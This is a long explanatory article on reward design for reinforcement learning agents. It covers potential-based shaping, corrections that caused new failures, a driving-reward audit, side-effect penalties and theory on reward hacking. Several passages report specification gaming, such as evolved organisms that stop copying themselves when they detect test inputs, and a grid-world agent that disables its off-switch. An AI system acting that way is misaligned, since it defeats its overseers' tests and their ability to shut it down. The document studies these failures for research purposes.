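The proof requires the potential to be 0 wherever an attempt ends. Grześ gives a counterexample in which an agent can choose between two goals. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the agent earns 109 for entering the first goal and 900 for entering the second, even though the second is worthless. The potentials of the states along the way cancel, but the final state's potential is never subtracted because the agent never leaves that state.

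Setting the final potential to 0 solves the problem. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the last move, but that only moves the problem one step earlier, because the states just before the two goals can also have unequal potentials. The rule also applies when a time limit ends an attempt, which is easy to forget because the last state may be an ordinary one. In the corridor, an attempt that runs out of time at position 1 should use Φ = 0 for that arrival, though position 1 keeps its usual potential in other attempts.

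Designers may also want to revise the potential as they or the agent learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee can still hold when they do. As Bahrpeyma explains it, the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the potential used when it arrived. If a state has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives and the designer lowers it to 3 before the agent leaves, subtracting 3 would leave the agent with an extra reward of 2.

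This is harder to get right in modern systems, because many algorithms store old moves and learn from them again later. If the program updates the potential for the arrival half of a stored move but not the departure half, the terms no longer cancel. It can safely recompute both halves with the current potential, but then the values the algorithm is trying to learn change with every revision, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will keep up with those changes.

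When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy to preserve. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies such that no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based shaping keeps the same equilibria. As with a single agent, a nonzero potential on a final state can break this guarantee. Grześ describes a two-player game that can end with a reward of 10, 9 or −10. Without shaping, ending at −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first player can avoid it by changing its opening move. A large potential on that final state makes ending there a new equilibrium. With a final potential of 0, the game keeps its two original equilibria, worth 10 and 9. The guarantee doesn't determine which of them the players will learn, so shaping could still leave both players with 9.

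### Why a safe potential can still slow learning

For at least some simple algorithms, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates. Q-learning, one such algorithm, keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. After every action, it shifts that action's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose initial estimates for each state *s* are higher by Φ(*s*).

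Both learners make identical updates when given the same experiences. In the second learner, the discounted value of the next state is higher by γΦ(*s′*) and the current estimate is higher by Φ(*s*). The difference, γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), equals the shaping reward that the first learner receives. The two also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between action values in a state, as they do in most standard methods. The equivalence may hold only loosely for learners that use neural networks.

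Because experience gradually overwrites a first guess, the method does no permanent harm even when the guess is poor, but a poor guess takes time to unlearn. Wiewiora warns that starting values strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal. If they are too low, that time can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

The ideal potential would be the true value of each state. In the corridor, these values are 2.43, 2.7 and 3. Including the task reward, every correct move would then earn exactly 0, and the two backward moves would earn −0.51 and −0.57. The agent could immediately tell a right move from a wrong one. Designers don't normally know the true values in advance, so Ng, Harada and Russell used rough estimates. In a grid where a move went the intended way at least 80% of the time, they estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8.

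Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learning agent the true values as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid. When all its estimates started at 0, the agent quickly found a good route. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates are too high, every action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it keeps trying others. If they are too low, it may stick with whichever wrong action it tried first.

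The size of the potential matters for a similar reason. Suppose the corridor's designer doubles it, so that position 2 has a potential of 4. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, but the final step now has a reward of 3 − 4 = −1. After its first success, an agent whose estimates start at 0 will rate entering the goal below any action it hasn't tried. Stepping back is worse, at −1.57, but the agent has to learn that. Müller and Kudenko derive a limit on the potential next to the goal that avoids this problem. For this agent, the limit is 3, the same as the goal reward.

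Small steps forward can also receive a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 gives 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104. At this γ, the agent has to raise its potential by about 1% in one step for the shaping reward to be positive. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially, so that the smallest rewarded step is the same size everywhere.

They also tested adding the same constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, a change the theory treats as irrelevant. In another grid task, with a reward only at the goal, the agent found the best route within 250,000 steps only if this constant matched its starting estimates. When each step gave a reward of −1 instead, runs with the matching constant either succeeded very quickly or failed completely. For estimates that start at 0, the matching constant is −20, which adds 20 to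 the reward for whichever move ends the attempt, even if it ends because time runs out. Some agents kept going back to the square where an earlier attempt had timed out and waiting there. In theory they would eventually have found the goal, but they did not find it in the time available, even though the shaping term satisfied every condition of the theorem.

The constant also mattered for agents with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only two of the constants tested produced agents that reliably reached the top. These are all small tasks, so it is hard to say how often the problem arises in larger ones. But they show that the guarantee applies to the behaviour an agent would eventually learn, which it may never reach if training is limited.

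### Why designers still need other terms

Potential-based shaping preserves any errors in the original reward function, so keeping the best policy unchanged is only useful if the designer wants that policy. For example, a potential based on the distance to the address will help the delivery robot reach the garden fence sooner, but the robot will still throw the scanned parcels over it.

A designer also can't use a potential to correct the error. Suppose the robot's designer wants it to keep away from pedestrians and gives a potential of −5 to every state in which it is too close to one. At γ = 0.99, the robot loses 4.95 when it comes too close. When it moves away on the next step, it gains 5, which is 4.95 after discounting and cancels the loss. An ordinary penalty works because moving away doesn't cancel it.

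Most of the reward terms for Rudin and colleagues' walking robot are not potential-based. They are meant to change the best policy from a violent walk to a smooth one, and potential-based terms leave the best policy unchanged.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of a running humanoid robot, describes an appealing approach in which engineers use simple task rewards to express the behaviour they want and add potentials only to help the robot learn it. It also observes that most successful robot learning has instead used direct bonuses and penalties, which aren't guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. Some of those terms were probably meant only as guidance, and the designers could have rewritten them as potentials. Designers still have to set the weights by hand for terms that express a real preference.

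## What new failures followed corrections in games, robots and vehicles?

A designer who wants to change which behaviour earns an agent the most reward has to change the reward function, retrain the agent and see what it does. An account can show that a correction caused a new failure only if it describes both the original fault and what the agent did after the fix. Some of the best-known accounts of bad rewards describe only the original fault.

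### A boat race with no second step

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. They wanted the boat to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others. They used the game's score as the reward, but the score goes up when a boat hits targets along the route, not when it makes progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

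DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, however, there was no separate reward for finishing that the targets could shape. If there had been, the designers could have fixed the problem by rewriting the target points as a potential, and the best policy would have been the one the finishing reward favoured. But if the score was the whole reward, adding a potential would not have changed the best policy, and the boat would have stayed in the lagoon.

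OpenAI suggested several remedies, including human demonstrations, human feedback and a reward inferred from many similar games. It warned that the last of these could also fail, since an agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road does little harm and apply that lesson where it does serious harm. OpenAI did not report trying any of these remedies on CoastRunners, so the case shows that a game score can be a poor proxy for winning a race, but not whether correcting the reward leads to new failures.

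### Creatures that scored without jumping

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from evolutionary search, which include new failures that followed corrections. In evolutionary search, a fitness function scores each candidate, and the program copies the high scorers with random changes. This is not reinforcement learning, but the designer has a similar job.

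Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, and first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high as before. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

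The correction stopped motionless towers from scoring. But a tall body still helped, because the new measure tracked a single block and a long pole could lift that block high. Scoring the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment might have worked better. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Krcah tried this.

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. To prevent runaway computation, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

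Other corrections in the collection worked. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to walk, so he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over instead. He then gave each creature time to settle before scoring began, and Lehman and colleagues report no new trick that got around this. In an experiment on learning which foods were poisonous, food and poison always alternated, so the evolved networks reversed their last response and ignored what the food was. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem. Charles Ofria needed three attempts. He wanted to remove any mutant digital organism that copied itself faster than its parent, so he tested each mutant separately. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. He made the test inputs match the normal ones, but the organisms evolved to perform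 the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line.

These stories can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Such a collection will underrepresent corrections that worked the first time, because they make dull anecdotes. Many failures are also missing, because researchers tend to treat them as a nuisance, fix them and publish only the final experiment. Lists also repeat cases. For example, DeepMind credits OpenAI for the CoastRunners boat story, so their two accounts count as one case.

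### Rewards added one by one for stacking bricks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They compared four reward functions, each giving more guidance than the one before.

| Reward at each time step | What the arm learned |
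|---|---|
| 1 when the bricks are stacked | Nothing |
| Also 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, but very slowly |
| Also 0.125 for having the fingers near the brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Also smooth rewards for approaching the brick and for carrying it towards the other one | The whole task |

This comparison makes the design process look tidier than it was. Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected failures while designing the reward terms. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. They don't say which point, but one on the underside could explain this, since turning a brick over raises its underside without lifting the brick. In another, the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking.

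In the third failure, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The grasping reward got the arm started but also discouraged it from finishing the task. With the weights in the table, holding the brick for the last 100 steps of an attempt earns 25, while spending ten of those steps without reward and the other 90 with the bricks stacked earns 90. If the weights were similar when the failure occurred, stacking was already the better policy and the arm had failed to discover it. The reward for carrying the brick, which rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the brick approaches its place, leads the arm to a position where a small further movement earns 1.

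Popov and colleagues do not report the order of these failures or which change fixed each one. They mention no new failure after the final version, and the trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. All of this work was in simulation.

The arm also learned the whole task without the extra terms, from the stacking reward alone, when attempts started at random points along the path of an already trained controller. But that controller had to be trained first, presumably with a more helpful reward.

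### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

To find out how common faulty rewards are, researchers have to examine rewards that weren't chosen for their faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details, and applied eight sanity checks.

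| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; of the 8 examined closely, none discussed a safety guarantee |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Does it encourage a loophole that the agent can learn? | One known case, a racing car that always tried to stay in the centre of the track |
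| Does it leave out something important? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count; a collision penalty can overlap with one for repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Is the description of the problem complete? | 1 of 10 papers gave all the details |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

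For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well for half the route and then crashes. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total. The delivery robot's original reward function has the same fault. It gives 0.01 per metre of progress and −5 per collision, so a robot that travels 600 metres and then hits somebody earns 6 − 5 = 1, while one that stays in the depot earns 0.

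This doesn't mean that seven research groups trained cars to crash, since a completed trip would normally score higher still. The question is how much risk a reward function accepts in return for completed trips. Knox and colleagues looked for the probability of success, *p*, at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

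where *G* is the total reward for each outcome. Suppose a successful 10 km trip is worth 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway is worth −10, and staying parked is worth 0. Driving then breaks even at one crash for every success, or one crash every 15 km. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to lower the value of a crashed trip to about −1,000,000.

Even the most risk-averse of the nine reward functions would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so it would be unfair to judge it by real-world crash rates. The calculations leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it would probably not improve the results, because a crash comes at the end of a drive and discounting would shrink its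 penalty.

The designers may have set such low penalties because an agent that still drives badly can respond to a high one by staying still, as Braun and colleagues' robot arm did. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Some penalties may have been low because an earlier version had produced a car that didn't move, but the audit can't confirm this because it examined only the final reward functions. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes and think that trial and error had probably removed them. If so, many corrections worked but were never reported.

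Adding a missing term to a reward can create a new problem. For example, a progress term in a driving reward might measure the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than checking for unintended incentives by hand, which it described as impractical for a task as complex as driving.

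### Penalties for side effects

A designer can't list everything that a robot should leave undamaged. One proposal is to add a single general penalty for changing the world:

$$\text{reward} = r - \beta\,d(s, s')$$

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* is the current state, *s′* is a baseline state, *d* measures the difference between them and β is the weight of the penalty. Research on the baseline has produced an unusually clear series of corrections and new failures, although researchers found these faults in small grid worlds built to expose them, not in working robots.

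Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues used three of these worlds in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. In Sushi, it has to reach a goal while a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and it should let the person eat. In Vase, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks.

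One of their measures of difference, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state, compared with the baseline. Pushing the box into a corner makes many states permanently unreachable, so it receives a larger penalty than pushing the box aside. The table gives results for the version that accounts for how long each state takes to reach. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired one.

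| Baseline for the penalty | Box | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| The starting state | Near 1 | **0** | Good |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Near 1 | Near 1 | **0** |
| The state if the agent had skipped its last action | Near 1 | Near 1 | Good |

With the starting state as the baseline, the penalty corrected the agent's behavior in Box but made it worse in Sushi. A person eating the dish is an irreversible change, so the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it. Without a penalty, it had left the dish alone most of the time. It could reach the goal in the same number of steps either way, so even a small penalty was enough to change its choice.

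Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this, because the person would have eaten anyway. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so an agent that saves it keeps getting penalized for the difference. To avoid that penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

The stepwise baseline repairs both faults. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and putting the vase back doesn't cancel the penalty. This version did well in all three worlds, but the tuning was generous because it relied on a measure of what the designer really wanted, which a designer who had it could have used as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each world and kept the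 one that scored best on that measure.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had introduced the stepwise baseline with a different measure of change. They gave the agent a set of extra goals, which could be random, and penalised changes in how well it could achieve them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

*Q*ᵢ is the return the agent could get on extra goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The idea is that breaking a machine, for instance, interferes with many possible goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify. The penalty is divided by the agent's total ability to achieve the extra goals and multiplied by a weight, λ.

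Krakovna and colleagues' full method chose the best behaviour in all five of their grid worlds, but replacing parts of it brought failures back. When the penalty measured change from the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. When it measured change from what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. In another world, the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled its off-switch. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the switch, because staying on increases what an agent can achieve. Penalising gains as well prevented this, but they note that it can also discourage useful changes.

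A simpler version that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. After one step of doing nothing, the agent could still disable it, so acting now seemed to make little difference. For an extra goal of staying on, with γ = 0.996, this comparison gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, whereas comparing staying on with being shut down would give 250. The full method avoids this problem by predicting what would happen over several steps of doing nothing, but Turner and colleagues gave it a perfect model of the world to make those predictions.

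The weight, λ, is also still hard to set. Reaching the goal ends the attempt and makes every extra goal unattainable, so a task reward of 1 shrinks to 1 − λ. At the usual setting of 0.67, finishing is worth 0.33, but if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system runs, using a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That would help set the weight, but a poor baseline could still cause problems.

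The stepwise baseline removes the reward for undoing harm as well as for undoing good. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the robot opens the door, it is penalized for the vase that would break, and it earns nothing for then closing the door. A baseline of never having acted would have given it a reason to close the door.

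Doing nothing isn't always safe either. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the penalty compares the result with what would happen if the agent did nothing, and in that case the crash would spill the coffee anyway. They suggest following the road as a better baseline. That would work for a car, but a designer would then have to define a safe default for each task, and a general penalty was attractive because it seemed to avoid that work.

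## Why can correcting one objective move the failure elsewhere?

Researchers have offered at least four explanations for why fixing one failure can produce another. Goals can compete for the same limited time or energy. A small change in a weight can switch the agent to very different behaviour. A more capable agent can find a fault that a weaker one missed. An agent that no longer gains reward from one shortcut can learn a similar one. Each explanation holds only under certain conditions, and those conditions also help predict when a correction should work.

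### When goals share a budget

Suppose a household robot has 12 working hours a day to divide between cleaning, gardening and cooking. Each job is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour is worth 1 and the fifth only 0.24. The designer forgets cooking and rewards only the other two jobs. The robot never cooks, so the designer adds cooking to the reward function and has to choose its weight.

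| Reward function | Cleaning | Gardening | Cooking | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and gardening only | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Cooking added with weight 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Cooking added with weight 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5.66 |
| Cooking added with weight 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 10.67 | 4.90 |

The split of time is best when an extra minute earns the same reward in every job. With square-root rewards, this makes the hours proportional to the squares of the weights, so a weight of 2 gives cooking four times as long as either of the other jobs. That correction raises the true value from 4.90 to 5.66, but it also cuts the time for cleaning and gardening by two thirds, which an owner who cares mainly about the garden would call a new failure.

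Even at the ideal weight of 1, each of the other jobs loses a third of its time, so a decline in the older goals is weak evidence against a correction. The designer needs to know whether the total went up. In this example, any weight between 0 and 4 gives a higher total than leaving cooking out, and any weight above 4 gives a lower one. Outside invented examples, there is seldom an exact total to check.

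The trade-off also depends on the robot already using its time well. If it spends four hours a day looking for its charger, it could learn to cook in those hours without neglecting the garden. Poorly trained agents probably waste a lot of time like this, so a correction made early in training may seem harmless at first and reduce performance on other objectives later.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about goals that a designer leaves out. In its model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources make it impossible to have more of all of them. A robot's reward function covers only some of these attributes. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, put the freed resources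 into a rewarded one and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

This alone needn't be a disaster. The robot that never cooks still provides a value of 4.90, which is better than the 3 it would provide by doing one hour of each job. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing an incomplete reward function, whichever attributes it covers, eventually makes the person worse off than any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. The cooking example fails the second, because the robot can't spend less than zero hours on cooking and the owner loses only a limited amount of value when it spends none.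 If the omitted job were checking the boiler for gas leaks, the loss could be far greater.

The paper's example, which uses made-up numbers, is a system that recommends posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best total score is 20, with 5 on each attribute. A system that maximises two attributes and lets the others fall to 0 scores about 7.1 on each of the two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's illustration, the total rises at first, then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the reward function includes.

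In this model, the designer has no reason to leave out a known goal. Adding a third attribute to the recommender's reward function with equal weight raises the total to 17.3, although the two original attributes each fall from 7.1 to 5.8. The fourth attribute stays at 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to have the robot leave unchanged every attribute that the reward function omits. This works perfectly in their model, but the designer has to protect attributes that nobody has listed, and the grid worlds with the vase and the conveyor belt show how hard that is. The other is to keep changing the reward function. They show that a designer can improve the outcome by rewarding the attributes that currently matter most and updating the list as the situation changes.

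Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome. In each round, the designer rewards only the goal where extra resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least, and holds the rest fixed. Suppose the agent starts with 6 hours of cleaning, 6 of gardening and 0 of cooking. The designer first rewards cleaning and cooking, which changes the hours to 3, 6 and 3. Rewarding cleaning and gardening then gives 4.5, 4.5 and 3, and rewarding cleaning and cooking again gives 3.75, 4.5 and 3.75. The value rises from 4.90 to 5.91, 5.97 and then 5.99, even though the reward function never covers more than two jobs at a time.

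The updating remedy requires a robot that doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the designer can react. If the robot can waste resources, it might sacrifice a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The designer must also know how much every goal currently matters, including goals outside the reward function. This assumption fits the recommender, whose designers know about community well-being but find it hard to measure, but not a designer who has never thought of pedestrians.

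### When a small change in weight flips the behaviour

The household robot's hours shift smoothly as the cooking weight changes. Other agents must choose between a few distinct behaviors, so changing a weight can have no effect over a wide range and a drastic effect at one point.

Suppose a delivery robot can learn three policies. The fast one scores 10 for speed and 2 for safety, the cautious one scores 4 and 7, and the moderate one scores 6.5 and 4. The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1.

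| Speed weight | Fast (10, 2) | Moderate (6.5, 4) | Cautious (4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | **8.40** | 6.00 | 4.60 |
| 0.50 | **6.00** | 5.25 | 5.50 |
| 0.46 | **5.68** | 5.15 | 5.62 |
| 0.45 | 5.60 | 5.13 | **5.65** |
| 0.20 | 3.60 | 4.50 | **6.40** |

The designer starts with a speed weight of 0.8, finds the robot too dangerous and lowers the weight to 0.5. The robot behaves the same, because the fast policy remains best until the weight falls below 5/11, or about 0.455. Lowering the weight from 0.46 to 0.45 then switches the robot to the cautious policy, which is 60% slower. To the designer this looks like a new fault, but raising the weight back above 5/11 makes the robot dangerous again.

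No choice of weights makes the moderate policy score highest, even though it is Pareto-optimal among the three, meaning that neither of the others beats it on one objective without losing on the other. The fast policy has a higher weighted sum than the moderate one whenever the speed weight is above 0.36, and the cautious policy does whenever the speed weight is below 0.55, so at least one of them always scores higher. This happens because the moderate policy lies below the straight line between the other two on a graph of speed against safety, and maximizing a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge.

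One reply is that the designer isn't missing anything. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the expected number of times the policy collects it, with later visits discounted. So if the robot picks the fast or the cautious policy at random at the start of each trip, its average scores are the two policies' scores weighted by how often it picks each. Using the fast policy on 5 trips in 12 and the cautious one on the other 7 gives an average of 6.5 for speed and 4.9 for safety, which matches the moderate policy's speed and exceeds its safety.

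Whether this mixture helps depends on what the designer wants from each trip. A pedestrian who meets the robot on one of its fast days gets a safety score of 2, whatever the average is. The robot must also choose between the policies only once per trip. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway, where choosing left or right once and sticking with it is very different from choosing again at every step. Training won't reliably find the mixture either, because at a speed weight of exactly 5/11 every mixture of the two policies earns the same reward, and at any other weight one of the pure policies earns more. A designer who wants the moderate policy could instead require a safety score of at least 4 and then maximise speed.

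Jumps like this require a gap between the behaviors available to the agent. If the robot could slow down by any amount, and each further reduction in speed added a little less safety than the last, changing the weights would shift it gradually from fast to cautious. The table also assumes that training finds the best policy. In practice, an agent that has already learned to drive fast may stay fast well below 0.455, because it would have to try the cautious policy to discover that caution now earns more reward.

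### When a stronger agent finds a fault that a weaker one missed

A correction can pass every test and still fail later because the agent has improved. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine deliberately faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks. They trained agents on each faulty reward, then scored the agents on the reward they had defined as true. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

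| Task | Fault in the reward function | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Road traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Weight on health too small | No | No |
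| Covid policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

One of the sudden changes happened on a simulated motorway, where a self-driving car had to merge from a slip road. The reward function used the average speed of all the cars in place of their average journey time. With small networks, the car merged and slowed the traffic slightly, but with large networks it stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Suppose ten cars are driving at 20 metres per second, and a car that merges brings all eleven down to 18. If it stops instead, the average is 200/11, or about 18.2, so stopping earns a higher reward even though the car's passenger never arrives.

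Before the change, the proxy and the true objective had favoured the same behaviour, so a designer testing small networks would have had no reason to revise the reward function. A high correlation between the two does not rule out reward hacking either. Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases with reward hacking, though less strongly in trained agents than in agents near the start of training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also defines reward hacking on the basis that a proxy can track the true reward under an ordinary policy and stop tracking it once an agent optimises the proxy.

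Four of the nine faults were wrong weights on the right goals, and only one of those four lowered the true reward as the networks grew. The other five left out, replaced or only partly measured something, and four of them lowered the true reward. This suggests that a designer should worry more about measuring the wrong thing than about a slightly wrong weight, but nine hand-made examples are too few to be sure. The count also depends on how strongly the agent is optimized. When the Riverraid agent whose reward put too little weight on smooth movement was trained for longer, instead of being given a larger network, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

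Some of the failures are also debatable. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge it from the perspective of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. Many doctors would call the safer treatment a success. In the Covid task, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before people can see the danger.

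The agents were tiny by current standards. In one traffic task, the trusted reference policy had a single hidden layer of four units. The work shows that sudden failures can happen as agents improve, but it provides little evidence of how often they happen in today's systems. Pan and colleagues also tested three simple detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one, using a measure where guessing scores 50%.

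Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies could never cause this problem, however the agent improved. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy would raise the return on one and lower it on the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. It gives some policies the same score even though one is better, but it never scores the worse policy higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

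Extending the cleaning-robot example shows how a correction can make things worse. Suppose the designer is using the safe proxy, notices that the kitchen is dirty, and adds a reward of 3 for cleaning it. The kitchen alone now earns 3, while the attic and bedroom together earn 2. If the robot's battery lasts long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, but not all three, the robot will switch from cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning only the kitchen. A kitchen reward of 2 or less could not have had this effect.

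Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy equally. For example, if a robot's true objective has weights of 0.45 for speed and 0.55 for safety, and its proxy weights them equally, then a change that adds 1.1 to speed and subtracts 1 from safety raises the proxy by 0.05 but lowers the true return by 0.055. If the agent can make small adjustments in every direction, such a change always exists unless the proxy's weights are in the same proportion as the true ones. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem. With a finite set of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

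The theorem applies equally to a proxy that is badly wrong and to one that is almost right, so it does not imply that corrections will fail. If the household robot's designer gives cooking a weight of 1.1 instead of the correct 1, the proxy is hackable, but the robot still achieves a value of 5.99 out of 6. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An agent may never come across the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly.

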